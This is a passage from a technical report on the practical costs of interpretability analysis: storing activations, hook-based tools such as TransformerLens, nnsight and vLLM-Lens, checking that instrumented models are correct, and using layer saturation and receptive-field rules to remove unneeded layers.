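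Storing activations is harder to justify for long documents. According to PyTorch's *TorchSpec*, a single 128,000-token document produces about 7 gigabytes of the activations needed to train a draft model for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, so 100,000 such documents would take about 700 terabytes. TorchSpec sends the activations over a fast network from the GPUs running the large model to the GPUs training the small one, without writing them to disk. LMSYS's *SpecForge* (2025) originally let developers choose between recomputing activations and storing about 12 terabytes of them. A later version, described in *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026), also streams them between separate groups of GPUs, which was about 10% faster in one test than running both models on the same GPUs.

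Streaming activations to another program becomes a problem when they arrive faster than that program can take them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and moves them to ordinary memory in the background. The system slowed batch processing by 0.4–6.8%, but if the activations exceed the capacity of the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer, it has to make the model wait or skip some requests. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) gives operators a similar choice between slowing the model down and dropping the oldest or newest activations. Dropping activations is fine for computing a rough average, but it could hide the brief event that a developer is trying to find.

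Work on draft models shows that developers will record activations on a large scale when they expect a clear benefit, in this case faster text generation. Storage is therefore an obstacle that developers will sometimes accept, but most interpretability analyses have no comparable benefit to justify the expense.

Recomputing activations is often the most practical choice for occasional questions. The example model's layers have about 6.4 billion weights, which take up 13 gigabytes. Activations for about 49,000 tokens take up the same space. For more tokens than that, storing the checkpoint and the text takes less space than storing the activations.

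The drawback is that queries can be slow. *DeepEverest* (2021) gives the example of finding the images that most resemble a given one according to a group of neurons. With 10,000 images and a late layer of the classifier ResNet-50, one query took more than two minutes, which is tedious for somebody exploring a network. Saving only selected activations can help. *iNNspector* (2024) stores part of the test set and its activations with each checkpoint, so a developer can explore that part immediately. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) kept running averages for everything it studied but saved neuron activations for each prompt for only 31 constructs, which took 147 gigabytes instead of 890.

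### During training or afterwards

Training already computes the network's activations, so live analysis needs no extra passes through the network. The developer can also act on the results before the run ends. In Shenk and colleagues' 2019 experiments with image classifiers, networks that were too small for the task tended to have high saturation from the start, so a developer could have stopped them early. The experiments used small images and did not measure how much training time such decisions would save.

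Keeping a full record of activations during training is rarely practical. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would train the example model on about 10,000 tokens a second and produce 2.7 gigabytes of activations a second. A cluster of 1,024 H100s would produce 2.7 terabytes a second. Live analysis therefore has to rely on summaries or samples, and the developer has to decide what to measure before knowing what will go wrong.

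A developer who analyses activations after training can ask new questions, use labelled inputs and compare different networks on the same data, without the risk that a mistake in the analysis code will crash the training run. But by then the developer has already paid for the training.

As a compromise, a separate GPU can analyse regular checkpoints while training continues. Checkpoints as frequent as those of OLMo 2 1B would let a developer notice a slow decline and stop the run. They would be less useful for sudden problems such as DeepSeek's loss spikes, which can begin and end between two checkpoints.

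GPU time spent on any of these analyses could instead go toward another training run. Each of Hugging Face's main ablations used 288 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. Running the finished model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. Recomputing activations would therefore take about 2 GPU-hours for a billion tokens, and less than a second for 40,000 tokens once the model has loaded. Measurements by Kim and colleagues support this estimate. Recording and compressing activations from their 4-billion-parameter model took 28.9 microseconds of GPU time per token, or about 8 GPU-hours per billion tokens.

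A live covariance measurement would add about 8 GPU-hours to the Hugging Face ablation at the 2.8% rate, or about 5 GPU-minutes if it used one token in a hundred. If the measurement led the developer to abandon a bad run after a tenth of the training, it would save 259 GPU-hours. The full measurement would therefore save as much compute as it used if it caught one such run in about every 30 runs measured, and the sampled one if it caught one in about every 3,000. These figures count only bad runs that the loss curve would have missed, and they leave out good runs that the developer stops by mistake.

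The comparison is less favourable if the developer has to train the changed network anyway to find out whether the change helped. The analysis is then done in addition to the ablation, and it saves computation only if it reduces the number of changes the developer has to try. Layer statistics and simple probes take so little computation that even a small reduction would be worthwhile. Training a dictionary of features takes far more, so it would have to avoid many more training runs to be worthwhile.

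## Software: getting at activations in real training and serving code

Even a measurement that takes little compute needs code that can read the activations. A few lines are enough for a small research model, but the software that companies use to train and serve large models is much harder to work with.

### How a hook works

Developers write most neural networks in PyTorch, a library that builds a network out of modules, each a whole layer or part of one. A developer can attach a function called a hook to a module, and PyTorch calls the hook whenever the module produces its output. The hook can copy the output for later analysis or replace it, so that the rest of the network uses the new values.

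*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives an example in which a hook sets three activations in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B to 10. This makes the model write "lie" where it would have written "truth". The change takes six lines of code.

A hook works only if PyTorch runs the module in the ordinary way and the module outputs the quantity the developer wants. Either condition can fail in production code.

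### Why hooks fail in production code

Moving numbers in and out of a GPU's main memory is slow, so engineers fuse several operations into one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU). The fused kernel keeps intermediate results in a small, fast memory and then discards them. Fast attention kernels, for example, never write out the full table of attention probabilities, which shows how much each token draws on the others. Users of *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library for reading model internals, must therefore switch to a slower form of attention to see that table.

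Fusing can also change what a layer returns. In a language model, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which most analyses record as the layer's main output. In Llama-type models, vLLM, a widely used engine for serving language models, delays this addition to combine it with the first step of the next layer. Each layer then returns two blocks of numbers, its latest contribution and the total before it. Khatri warns that a standard hook takes only the first block and so misses the residual stream. Because the two have the same shape, this causes no error, and a probe receives numbers it was never trained on. To get the residual stream, the hook has to add the two blocks and store the sum separately, since vLLM later overwrites both.

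Sometimes the hook doesn't run at all. vLLM records a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays it to avoid the delay of going through Python at every step. A hook is a Python function, so the replay skips it. Khatri's Undercurrent works on vLLM only with these graphs turned off, which makes vLLM somewhat slower.

Serving engines also mix requests together. vLLM puts tokens from many users into one table, with one row per token. Requests join and leave at every step, and a long prompt may take several steps, so a hook that receives the whole table has to match rows to requests again each time.

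When a model is too big for one GPU, engineers can split each layer's weights across GPUs, put different layers on different GPUs, or spread out the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. A hook on one GPU may then capture only part of a layer's activations, or none from the layer the developer cares about. The residual stream is the easiest part to get because GPUs that share a layer each end up with a full copy, while values inside the layer usually stay divided among them. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), interpretability methods have been largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU use of models above 10 billion parameters.

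Training code often discards activations to save memory and recomputes them during the backward pass, so a hook inside a recomputed layer usually runs twice for each batch. Counting every token twice doesn't change a mean or covariance, but it doubles the computation needed for the measurement and puts duplicates into a stored sample.

This code also changes quickly. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its training software list new fused operations, changes to recomputation, and reuse of the memory that passes data between GPUs. They also list fixes to how the software limits and combines gradients (the signals for changing the weights) when a model is split across GPUs. NVIDIA's own engineers made mistakes in these calculations, so a developer who adds a new measurement should expect to make some too.

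### Reimplementing the model or wrapping it

Researchers have built libraries so that they don't have to write every hook by hand. The best known is TransformerLens. Nanda created it after leaving Anthropic because, he explains in its notes, he was frustrated that open-source tools helped people use or train models but rarely helped them examine their internals.

The first two versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every model in a uniform form. A researcher could write an analysis once and run it on GPT-2 or Llama, using the same names for the same places in each model and accessing values that the original code did not expose. But someone had to translate each new architecture by hand. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes any difference between the reimplementation and the original as "a latent source of bugs", and says that support for new models lagged behind the field. Version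 2 launched with roughly two dozen model families.

The old design also changed the activations to make some analyses simpler. By default, it merged some of the scaling inside each layer into the neighbouring weights and shifted other weights to have a mean of zero. The model's predictions should stay the same apart from rounding, but a probe trained on the changed activations may not work on the original model.

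Rounding is a bigger problem in mixture-of-experts models because a tiny error can make the router choose a different expert, and the results may then differ a great deal. In 16-bit tests on Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, the errors in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

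The alternative is to wrap the original code. With nnsight, the developer opens a block of Python and refers to a layer's output as if it already existed. The library then runs those lines when the model produces that output. This shortened Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' example from six lines to three. nnsight works with any PyTorch network, and version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, includes wrappers for Hugging Face's models, image generators and vLLM. A developer testing a new kind of layer can therefore use nnsight immediately, whereas the old TransformerLens would have required a new implementation.

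Pyvene also wraps the original network, but the user describes the intervention in a configuration that can be saved and shared. This suits experiments that make many similar changes. According to Khatri's comparison of tools, which he last reviewed in October 2026, pyvene did not run inside vLLM.

A library that wraps the original code also inherits its inconsistencies. Dumas describes how version 4.54 of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, changed Llama and Qwen layers to return a single block of numbers instead of a list containing one. Code that took the first item of the output had previously received activations for the whole batch. After the change, it received only those for the first text and could keep running without an error. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many experiments. His library adds uniform names and automatic tests to nnsight, and the tests caught the problem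 on the first day.

TransformerLens now uses wrapping too. Version 3, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face code and uses an adapter for each architecture to give the model's parts uniform names. At launch it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, including mixture-of-experts models. It leaves the weights unchanged by default but offers the old processing as an option. The reimplemented models still work but are deprecated. At launch, version 3 had no settled way to spread a model over several GPUs, so it remained better suited to small and medium-sized models.

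This change settles much of the debate over the two designs. Writing an adapter takes less work than rewriting a model, and the result is closer to what the developer will use. But the "original" model is still Hugging Face's version. A company's own training code may compute the same layer slightly differently, and a new architecture may not have a Hugging Face version.

### Speed

Speed depends less on the choice of library than on the engine underneath it. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran a standard intervention with 32 examples on Llama-3.1 8B, TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene each took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds. Loading the model took about 21 seconds in TransformerLens, which was then still a reimplementation, and about 6 seconds in the others.

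The differences are larger when the model generates a lot of text. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in in the UK AI Security Institute's public repository, records activations inside vLLM. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model while recording one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times faster than ordinary hooks on Hugging Face's code, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

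These figures favour the plug-in somewhat, since its developers ran the test on the cluster they had optimised it for. They also found that an unreleased version of nnsight matched the plug-in on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. Several nnsight releases have followed, so the gap may have closed.

More importantly, such tools now work on very large models. The plug-in's developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The same test took about two minutes on a 27-billion-parameter model. At least for probes and steering vectors, internal analysis is therefore now practical above 10 billion parameters. The plug-in handles only the residual stream, and its developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for other kinds of analysis.

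### Checking that an instrumented model is still the same model

A developer can find most of the errors described above with a short test:

1. Choose a few dozen texts of different lengths. Load the same checkpoint with and without the tool, using 32-bit numbers if they fit in memory.
2. Run the original model twice, the second time with a different batch size, and note how much its outputs vary. No comparison can be more exact than this.
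3. Attach the tool without changing any activation, and compare the scores for every possible next token. In a mixture-of-experts model, also check that the router picks the same experts.
4. Compare the recorded activations, token by token, with those from a simpler implementation.
5. Write a layer's output back unchanged, which should have no effect, and then set it to zero, which should.
6. Repeat the test with the precision, batch size and number of GPUs of the real job, and again after every software upgrade.

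For step 4, a convenient measure is the relative error between the recorded activation $a'$ and the reference $a$:

$$r = \frac{\lVert a' - a \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

Khatri accepts errors up to 0.001 in 32-bit numbers. Reading the wrong block of numbers from vLLM gives an error of around 1, so this mistake is easy to distinguish from an acceptable error. He runs the test on tiny networks with random weights, so it takes little enough compute to repeat before each release.

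Comparing outputs alone, as in step 3, would miss this mistake, because a hook that only reads activations doesn't affect the output, even if it reads from the wrong place. The old TransformerLens processing could also pass this comparison, because it changed the activations but preserved the predictions.

### What experiment trackers have that these tools lack

Almost every team records its training runs with an experiment tracker, a program that stores and plots numbers such as the loss. Trackers are easy to adopt partly because they don't require any details of the network. The developer's code only has to send a name, a step and a number.

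Researchers also have to specify where in the network an internal measurement came from, and there is no common way to do that. The table lists several names for the residual stream after layer 5, counting from zero.

| Source of the name | Name |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's GPT-2 code | Output of `model.transformer.h[5]` |
| Hugging Face's Llama code | Output of `model.model.layers[5]` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` |
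| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| Undercurrent | Layer 5, `residual_stream` |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | $x^{6}$ |

The last name has a different number because the survey counts the states between layers, starting with the model's input. Someone who copies "6" from a paper into code could easily record the wrong layer and still get plausible results.

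File formats also vary. Nnsight's original design stored an experiment as a graph in JSON, while Undercurrent lists what to record in a different text format. TorchLens saves activations in its own portable bundles. Its pepy.tech page showed about 95,000 downloads by mid-2026, including automated ones. Other tools could copy Undercurrent's example for training a probe, which saves the probe's weights with a description of the layer, kind of activation and token position it was trained on, so that the program can later attach the probe to the right place.

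Developers would also benefit from a shared collection of correct activations or saturation values for well-known checkpoints, so that they could check their results as they check benchmark scores against published ones. No such collection seems to exist. TransformerLens 3 comes closest, with a test suite that compares each adapter's outputs with the Hugging Face model's and publishes which models pass. The suite does not yet cover state-space models, an alternative to the usual language model design, but the project tests those separately.

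This software needs constant upkeep, often from only a few people. Bryce Meyer designed most of TransformerLens 3, and a request for $10,000 to fund his work was posted on Manifund, a website for funding projects. He then had to step back, and Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026. The tools for vLLM also rely on undocumented parts of the engine. Undercurrent supports only one minor version of vLLM and will not run on others, so its users have to delay upgrades or wait for a new release.

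Coding agents could make upkeep much easier. Larson is building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters for new architectures, a task that suits agents because the test suite can check the result. The developers of vLLM-Lens found that agents could add hooks to the plug-in fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. If agents get better at this, the shortage of maintainers will matter less than the lack of agreed names and reference values, which people still have to decide on.

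### Proposals for making access easier

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs, so researchers don't have to run them on their own machines. A researcher writes an ordinary nnsight experiment and adds one setting, and the library sends the experiment to the server, which returns only the requested values. Several people can use one copy of a model without interfering with one another. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, using NDIF was faster in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests than loading and running the model on their own machine.

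They built the service partly because interpretability research was lagging behind the models. They examined 184 papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Engineering difficulty is one possible reason researchers used weaker models. Another is that small models are good enough for many research questions, as Nanda argues in the notes to TransformerLens.

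NDIF is less useful to somebody developing a model, because it hosts a selection of finished models and a developer needs to examine private checkpoints that may exist for only a day. The code is public, so a company could run the software on its own servers. Anthropic built an internal system called Garcon for a similar purpose. But a team with enough GPUs to train a model can usually run that model for analysis too.

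Shared collections have a similar limit, because each analysis is specific to one set of weights. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers publish dictionaries of features and other analyses of particular models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens (a method for reading concepts from intermediate layers) and provide code, ready-made lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Anyone fine-tuning one of the covered models can start from such material without repeating the computation. But the analyses become less reliable as fine-tuning changes the model, and they are no help with a model trained from scratch.

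Building support into serving engines looks more promising. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that solves the CUDA graph problem by setting aside a fixed block of memory for each layer and making the copying step part of the recorded graph, so every replay saves the activations. The paper reports only a small slowdown in generation. Users list the layers or attention heads they want in a configuration file, which others can reuse for the same model.

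Serving engines already expose internal values when operators have a use for them. vLLM passes activations to the draft models that speed up generation, and NVIDIA added an option to its serving software that returns which experts handled a request. An official, documented way to read activations would be a modest extension, and plug-in developers would no longer have to keep up with changes to the engine's internals. It would also help during reinforcement learning, when developers commonly use serving engines to generate answers, but not during pretraining.

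For pretraining, the most direct solution is to add measurements to the model code. Anyone can do this with fully open projects such as Olmo 3, and companies that train their own models can do it privately. A measurement written into a layer needs no hook. The compiler treats it as part of the network, so it can keep working after engineers fuse or compile the surrounding operations. However, someone has to maintain the extra code in the most delicate part of the system, where a mistake could slow down or crash an expensive run. That risk is reasonable for a few lines that update a running total in each layer, but much less so for a whole interpretability library.

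## A cheap measurement taken during training: layer saturation and the removal of unneeded layers

Layer saturation can be computed from the running totals described earlier, so a developer can follow it while a network trains. Shenk and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to help developers choose an architecture. Members of the same group then wrote software to measure it and used their observations to form a rule for removing layers. Their work addresses the barriers of computation, software and usefulness together, so it is a good test of whether removing them is enough to make such analysis routine.

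### Computing saturation

The covariance matrix of a layer with $d$ dimensions has $d$ eigenvalues. Each is the variance along one direction in activation space. The first direction captures as much variance as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. With the eigenvalues in descending order, saturation is

$$s = \frac{k}{d}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number for which

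$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \geq 0.99$$

Suppose a layer has eight dimensions, with eigenvalues 50, 30, 12, 6.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 100. The first four account for 98.5% of the variance and the first five for 99.3%, so $k$ is 5 and the saturation is 5/8, or 62.5%. With a 98% threshold, $k$ would be 4 and the saturation would be 50%.

Most research on saturation uses convolutional networks, which are image classifiers whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces one number at every position. The software counts each position as a separate observation, so a layer has as many dimensions as it has filters.

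In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) tested whether the ignored directions matter by removing them. They trained 26 copies of VGG13, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, then deleted the low-variance directions from the output of every hidden layer. Keeping 99.6% of the variance left accuracy statistically unchanged, but keeping 99% lowered it by 1.8 percentage points. The usual threshold therefore leaves out some directions that the network uses. It is still adequate for comparing layers, and the pattern across layers barely changed when the team trained two other networks 100 times each.

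### Tails of low saturation

In some networks, saturation drops partway through the layers and stays low. Richter and colleagues call this a tail if it spans at least three consecutive layers whose average saturation is at most half that of the rest of the network. They admit that this definition misses some patterns that look like tails.

They used probes to find out what the layers in a tail contribute. When they trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, the later layers formed a tail, and probe accuracy stopped rising where the tail began. The network's final accuracy was 84.61%. When they enlarged the same photographs to 224 pixels, the size ResNet18 was designed for, the processing was spread more evenly across the layers and accuracy reached 92.55%. At 1,024 pixels, the early layers had low saturation instead, and accuracy fell to 86.77%. Enlarging a photograph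 adds no information, so the tail seems to come from a mismatch between the network and the image size.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues independently found much the same thing in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023). In VGG19, a probe on the seventh layer already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compressed the representation into about ten dimensions, one for each class.

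The finished network depends on these layers even though they hardly make the classes easier to separate. *Size Matters* (2021) describes them as turning into near pass-through layers during training, but when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's performance deteriorated significantly. A developer therefore can't just delete these layers and leave everything else alone. The shorter network needs a new classifier at the point of the cut, or new training from the start. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG19 from the start, and these performed about as well as the original unless they were shorter than the part before the tunnel.

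### Delve

In the paper that introduced Delve, their library for measuring saturation, Shenk and colleagues explain why they thought earlier tools had not been used in practical development. Their biggest concern was how much computation the analysis required and how hard it was to fit into a developer's workflow. Probes and methods for comparing representations need extra, computationally intensive procedures after training, which had mostly limited them to small academic datasets. Other tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output, but it's hard to use those highlights to make decisions about the architecture.

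Using Delve takes only a few extra lines in a PyTorch training script. The developer creates a tracker for the network, and Delve attaches a hook to each layer it supports. The hooks update the running totals as batches go through. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the developer calls a function that computes every layer's saturation, saves it and resets the totals. Delve can write the results to a spreadsheet file, plots or TensorBoard, a widely used experiment tracker.

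Richter and colleagues estimate that updating the totals takes about as many operations as the layer's own forward pass. That is right for a fully connected layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, but too high for most convolutional layers. For a layer of 3×3 filters with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, updating the totals for the covariance matrix takes about a ninth as many multiplications as the forward pass. Delve can also work from a sample.

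Delve's main limitation is that, according to its source code, it tracks only two-dimensional convolutions, fully connected (linear) layers and LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. A transformer contains many linear layers, so Delve will attach to one without an error. But the code treats any output with a separate entry for each token as if it came from an LSTM, and by default keeps only the last token of each text. The developer would get a plausible number based on a small and unusual sample. Delve also does its own calculations on one device, even if the network is spread over several.

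Development of Delve has stopped or nearly stopped. The latest release was on 31 March 2023, according to RepositoryStats. In October 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded no changes to the code in the previous year, 425 downloads in the previous month and no other packages that depended on Delve. Shenk and Richter had made 455 of the project's 468 commits.

The measurement takes little compute and has convenient software, but it attracted few users. This is weak evidence about the measurement itself, because a developer can write the same calculation in a few dozen lines, and interest was moving from convolutional networks to transformers. Still, it suggests that compute and inconvenience weren't the only things holding developers back.

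### From saturation to a rule about image size

The group's next step was to predict where a tail would start. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, used the receptive field, which is the area of the input image that can influence a single number in a layer's output. For a network whose layers follow one another in a single chain, the width of the receptive field after layer $l$ is

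$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,G_l$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the layer's filters, and $G_l$ is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A layer's stride is the number of positions its filters move at a time. The calculation starts from a single pixel, so $r_0 = 1$ and $G_1 = 1$. A stride of 2 halves the width of the layer's output, so each later filter covers twice as much of the original image.

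They hypothesized that a layer stops being useful once its input already has a receptive field wider than the image, because the layer can't take in any more of the image. They call the first such layer the border layer.

VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and a stride of 1. Pooling layers between groups of them take the largest value in each 2×2 square, with a stride of 2. The receptive fields, in pixels, are as follows.

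| Layer | Field of its input | Added | Field of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 2 × 1 | 5 |
| Pooling | 5 | 1 × 1 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 6 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 10 | 2 × 2 | 14 |
| Pooling | 14 | 1 × 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 16 | 2 × 4 | 24 |
| Convolution 6 | 24 | 2 × 4 | 32 |
| Convolution 7 | 32 | 2 × 4 | 40 |
| Pooling | 40 | 1 × 4 | 44 |
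| **Convolution 8** | **44** | 2 × 8 | 60 |
| Convolution 9 | 60 | 2 × 8 | 76 |
| Convolution 10 | 76 | 2 × 8 | 92 |
| Pooling | 92 | 1 × 8 | 100 |
| Convolution 11 | 100 | 2 × 16 | 132 |
| Convolution 12 | 132 | 2 × 16 | 164 |
| Convolution 13 | 164 | 2 × 16 | 196 |
| Pooling | 196 | 1 × 16 | 212 |

With 32-pixel images, the input to convolution 7 has a receptive field exactly as wide as the image, so it does not exceed the limit. The input to the third pooling layer does, but that layer has no weights to train. Convolution 8 is therefore the first unproductive convolution, and the measured saturation tail in VGG16 also starts there.

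The reasoning behind the rule is rough. For a position near one corner of the image, a field 44 pixels wide still doesn't reach the opposite corner. Richter and Pal (2022), in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, call the analysis an oversimplification and cite work showing that the area that actually influences a position is much smaller than the formula implies. They also count a layer as unproductive if its input field equals the image width, which would add convolution 7 to the list.

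Support for the rule is mostly empirical. Richter and colleagues found that probes stopped improving at the predicted layer in four VGG networks of different depths, on two datasets. The rule also worked for ResNets once they measured the path with the smallest receptive field, because shortcuts let information skip layers. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (Richter, Malihi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rule held even when networks were short of capacity. VGG networks with an eighth of the original number of filters in every layer still made almost no use of the layers after the border.

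### How much accuracy the changes gained

In their main test, Richter and colleagues replaced the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier, then trained each shortened network ten times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy improved for every VGG, ResNet and multi-path network they tried, with fewer weights and less computation. In a separate quick test, they removed the tail of VGG19, which cut its weights from 20.2 million to 2.4 million and its operations per image from 399 million to 229 million. Accuracy rose from 86.63% to 89.35%.

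A developer can instead keep all the layers and make the receptive field grow more slowly. ResNets begin with two layers that shrink the image. Removing that shrinking raised ResNet34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.76% to 92.21%, and ResNet18's from 84.61% to 91.95%. It also requires more computation, because every later layer works on a larger grid. ResNet18 went from 0.04 to 0.56 billion operations per image, a factor of 14. Richter and colleagues report an increase from 0.76 to 1.16 billion for ResNet34, but the 0.76 is probably a misprint for 0.076, since the same change should multiply both networks' computation by a similar amount.

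These are large gains, but the starting points were poor. The standard ResNets were built for 224-pixel images, and their designers had already published a CIFAR version that starts with an ordinary 3×3 convolution. A developer who looked up that version would have got much of the improvement without measuring anything. When Richter and Pal later compared their modified networks with hand-designed ones from other research, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 percentage points for ResNet50 and 1.6 for both VGG16 and MobileNetV2. These figures are approximate because the training recipes may have differed, but they are probably closer to what a competent developer could expect than the earlier gains of seven to nine points.

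Richter and Pal acknowledged that the inefficiencies in the earlier work were not design flaws, because researchers had used the networks in a setting they weren't built for. So they looked for unproductive layers at the image size each network was designed for. They defined a network's minimum feasible resolution as the largest of its layers' receptive fields, each measured along the smallest path. If this is at least as large as the image, the network can't make full use of every layer. Of the 42 networks they list, 17 failed this test, including small versions of EfficientNet and all five sizes of ConvNeXt.

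They then modified the failing designs and trained them on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every modified network they report was more accurate than the original, although they trained only one variant of each kind of change and didn't tune it. The gains were usually about a point or less:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Operations per image, in billions |
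|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.1% | 76.3% | 19.7 → 51.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 73.8% | 74.6% | 0.59 → 1.39 |
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 67.2% | 70.6% | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt T | 82.1% | 83.1% | 4.5 → 17.8 |
| ConvNeXt L | 84.3% | 84.7% | 34.4 → 137.5 |

For the first three networks, the "before" scores come from Richter and Pal's own retraining of the originals. The newer training recipe alone raised MobileNetV1's score by 3.2 points from the published 70.6%, and the change of architecture added only 0.8.

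All of these changes also increased computation, which a developer could have used for a bigger standard network instead. ConvNeXt S, the next size up, matches the modified ConvNeXt T's 83.1% with half the computation. Similarly, the modified EfficientNet B0 reached 78.5% with either 0.94 or 1.78 billion operations, depending on which of the paper's tables is right, while the unmodified B1 reached 79.1% with 0.74 billion. The bigger standard networks have more weights, so the method is useful to a developer limited mainly by memory, but it looks like a poor choice for one limited by computing time.

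Some competing methods learn during training how much to shrink the image. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, two of these methods beat Richter and Pal's modified VGG16 and ResNet50 by 1.3 to 1.9 points, but both did worse on MobileNetV2.

### Whether developers still need the measurement

The receptive field rule needs only the filter sizes, strides and image size. A developer can apply it on paper before training, and Richter and Pal wrote a toolbox that reads the necessary details from a PyTorch or TensorFlow model. One group of researchers found the rule with the help of saturation and probes, but others can use it without recording activations. The rule is therefore a success for internal analysis, though not for its routine use.

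The live measurement still seems useful, because tails appear to have causes that the formula misses. Masarczyk and colleagues found tunnels in fully connected networks, where the receptive field doesn't grow because every unit in the first layer already takes the whole image as input. The number of classes also mattered. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so the formula gives the same answer for both, but in ResNet34, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and not until layer 29 for CIFAR-100.

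Evidence from larger images is consistent with the rule, although the tunnel doesn't disappear. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) criticises the early tunnel experiments for using only 32-pixel images. It describes two identical 17-layer networks trained on the same photographs at different sizes. The tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with 32-pixel images but only layers 13 to 16 with 224-pixel images.

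A developer could also detect a tail of unneeded layers very early in training. In Masarczyk and colleagues' VGG19, the deeper layers' representations collapsed to about ten dimensions within the first 75 training steps. Stopping a run then would save nearly all of its compute. But a developer who already suspects that a network is too deep can train a few shorter ones, which is quick for small image classifiers. Measuring saturation saves the most when each run takes a lot of compute, but the experiments so far have mostly used networks that take little compute to train.

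Saturation may also help with choosing a network's width, which the receptive field formula doesn't address. Richter and colleagues trained ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at three widths. At full width, average saturation was 12% and accuracy was 79.8%. With half as many filters, saturation was 21% and accuracy 81.5%, and with an eighth as many, they were 47% and 77.2%. From this and similar tests, they recommend an average saturation of 20–30%. They also give the best range as 20–40%, so the target is approximate, and it is based on only a handful of convolutional designs. They warn against adjusting layers one at a time, because shortcuts, downsampling and 1×1 filters, all common in modern networks, disturb a single layer's saturation.

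### Transformers

The receptive field rule has no direct counterpart in a standard language model, because attention lets each token use information from any earlier token, starting at the first layer. The rule would therefore wrongly mark nearly every layer as unproductive. Saturation can still be computed for any layer, but a low value may mean something different in a transformer.

The closest work is *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), which tracked covariance eigenvalues while training GPT-2 and Llama-style models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It measured them just before and after the nonlinear step in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. It computed four summaries of the eigenvalues, including a measure of effective dimensionality, instead of counting directions up to a threshold.

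In one of their comparisons, GPT-2 models trained without a positional encoding (a signal that tells the model where each token is) used few dimensions in their middle and deeper layers, a pattern that resembles a tail. Models with rotary encoding, a common method, used more dimensions in those layers and had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), 15.20 instead of 16.78. The low-dimensional layers were therefore a sign of a worse model, but a better design fixed the problem, and removing the layers might have done harm.

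Jha and Reagen propose that developers use these measurements in short runs to rank architectures. Across eight versions of GPT-2 with different feed-forward widths, the final measurements mostly tracked perplexity closely. However, width probably causes the changes in both, so the result doesn't show that developers would learn more from the eigenvalues than from the loss. Jha and Reagen also say that their measurements don't directly predict how well a model will do on later tasks, and that computing all the eigenvalues takes a lot of computation in wide layers.

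Their earlier study, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025), also examines width. As feed-forward layers got wider, the extra dimensions mostly carried little variance, while the number of dominant directions grew slowly and unevenly. This could help a developer avoid adding width that the model won't use. Neither study removed layers, and there seems to be no published test of whether a developer could do without a run of low-saturation layers in a language model.

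## The cost of breaking a large model into readable parts

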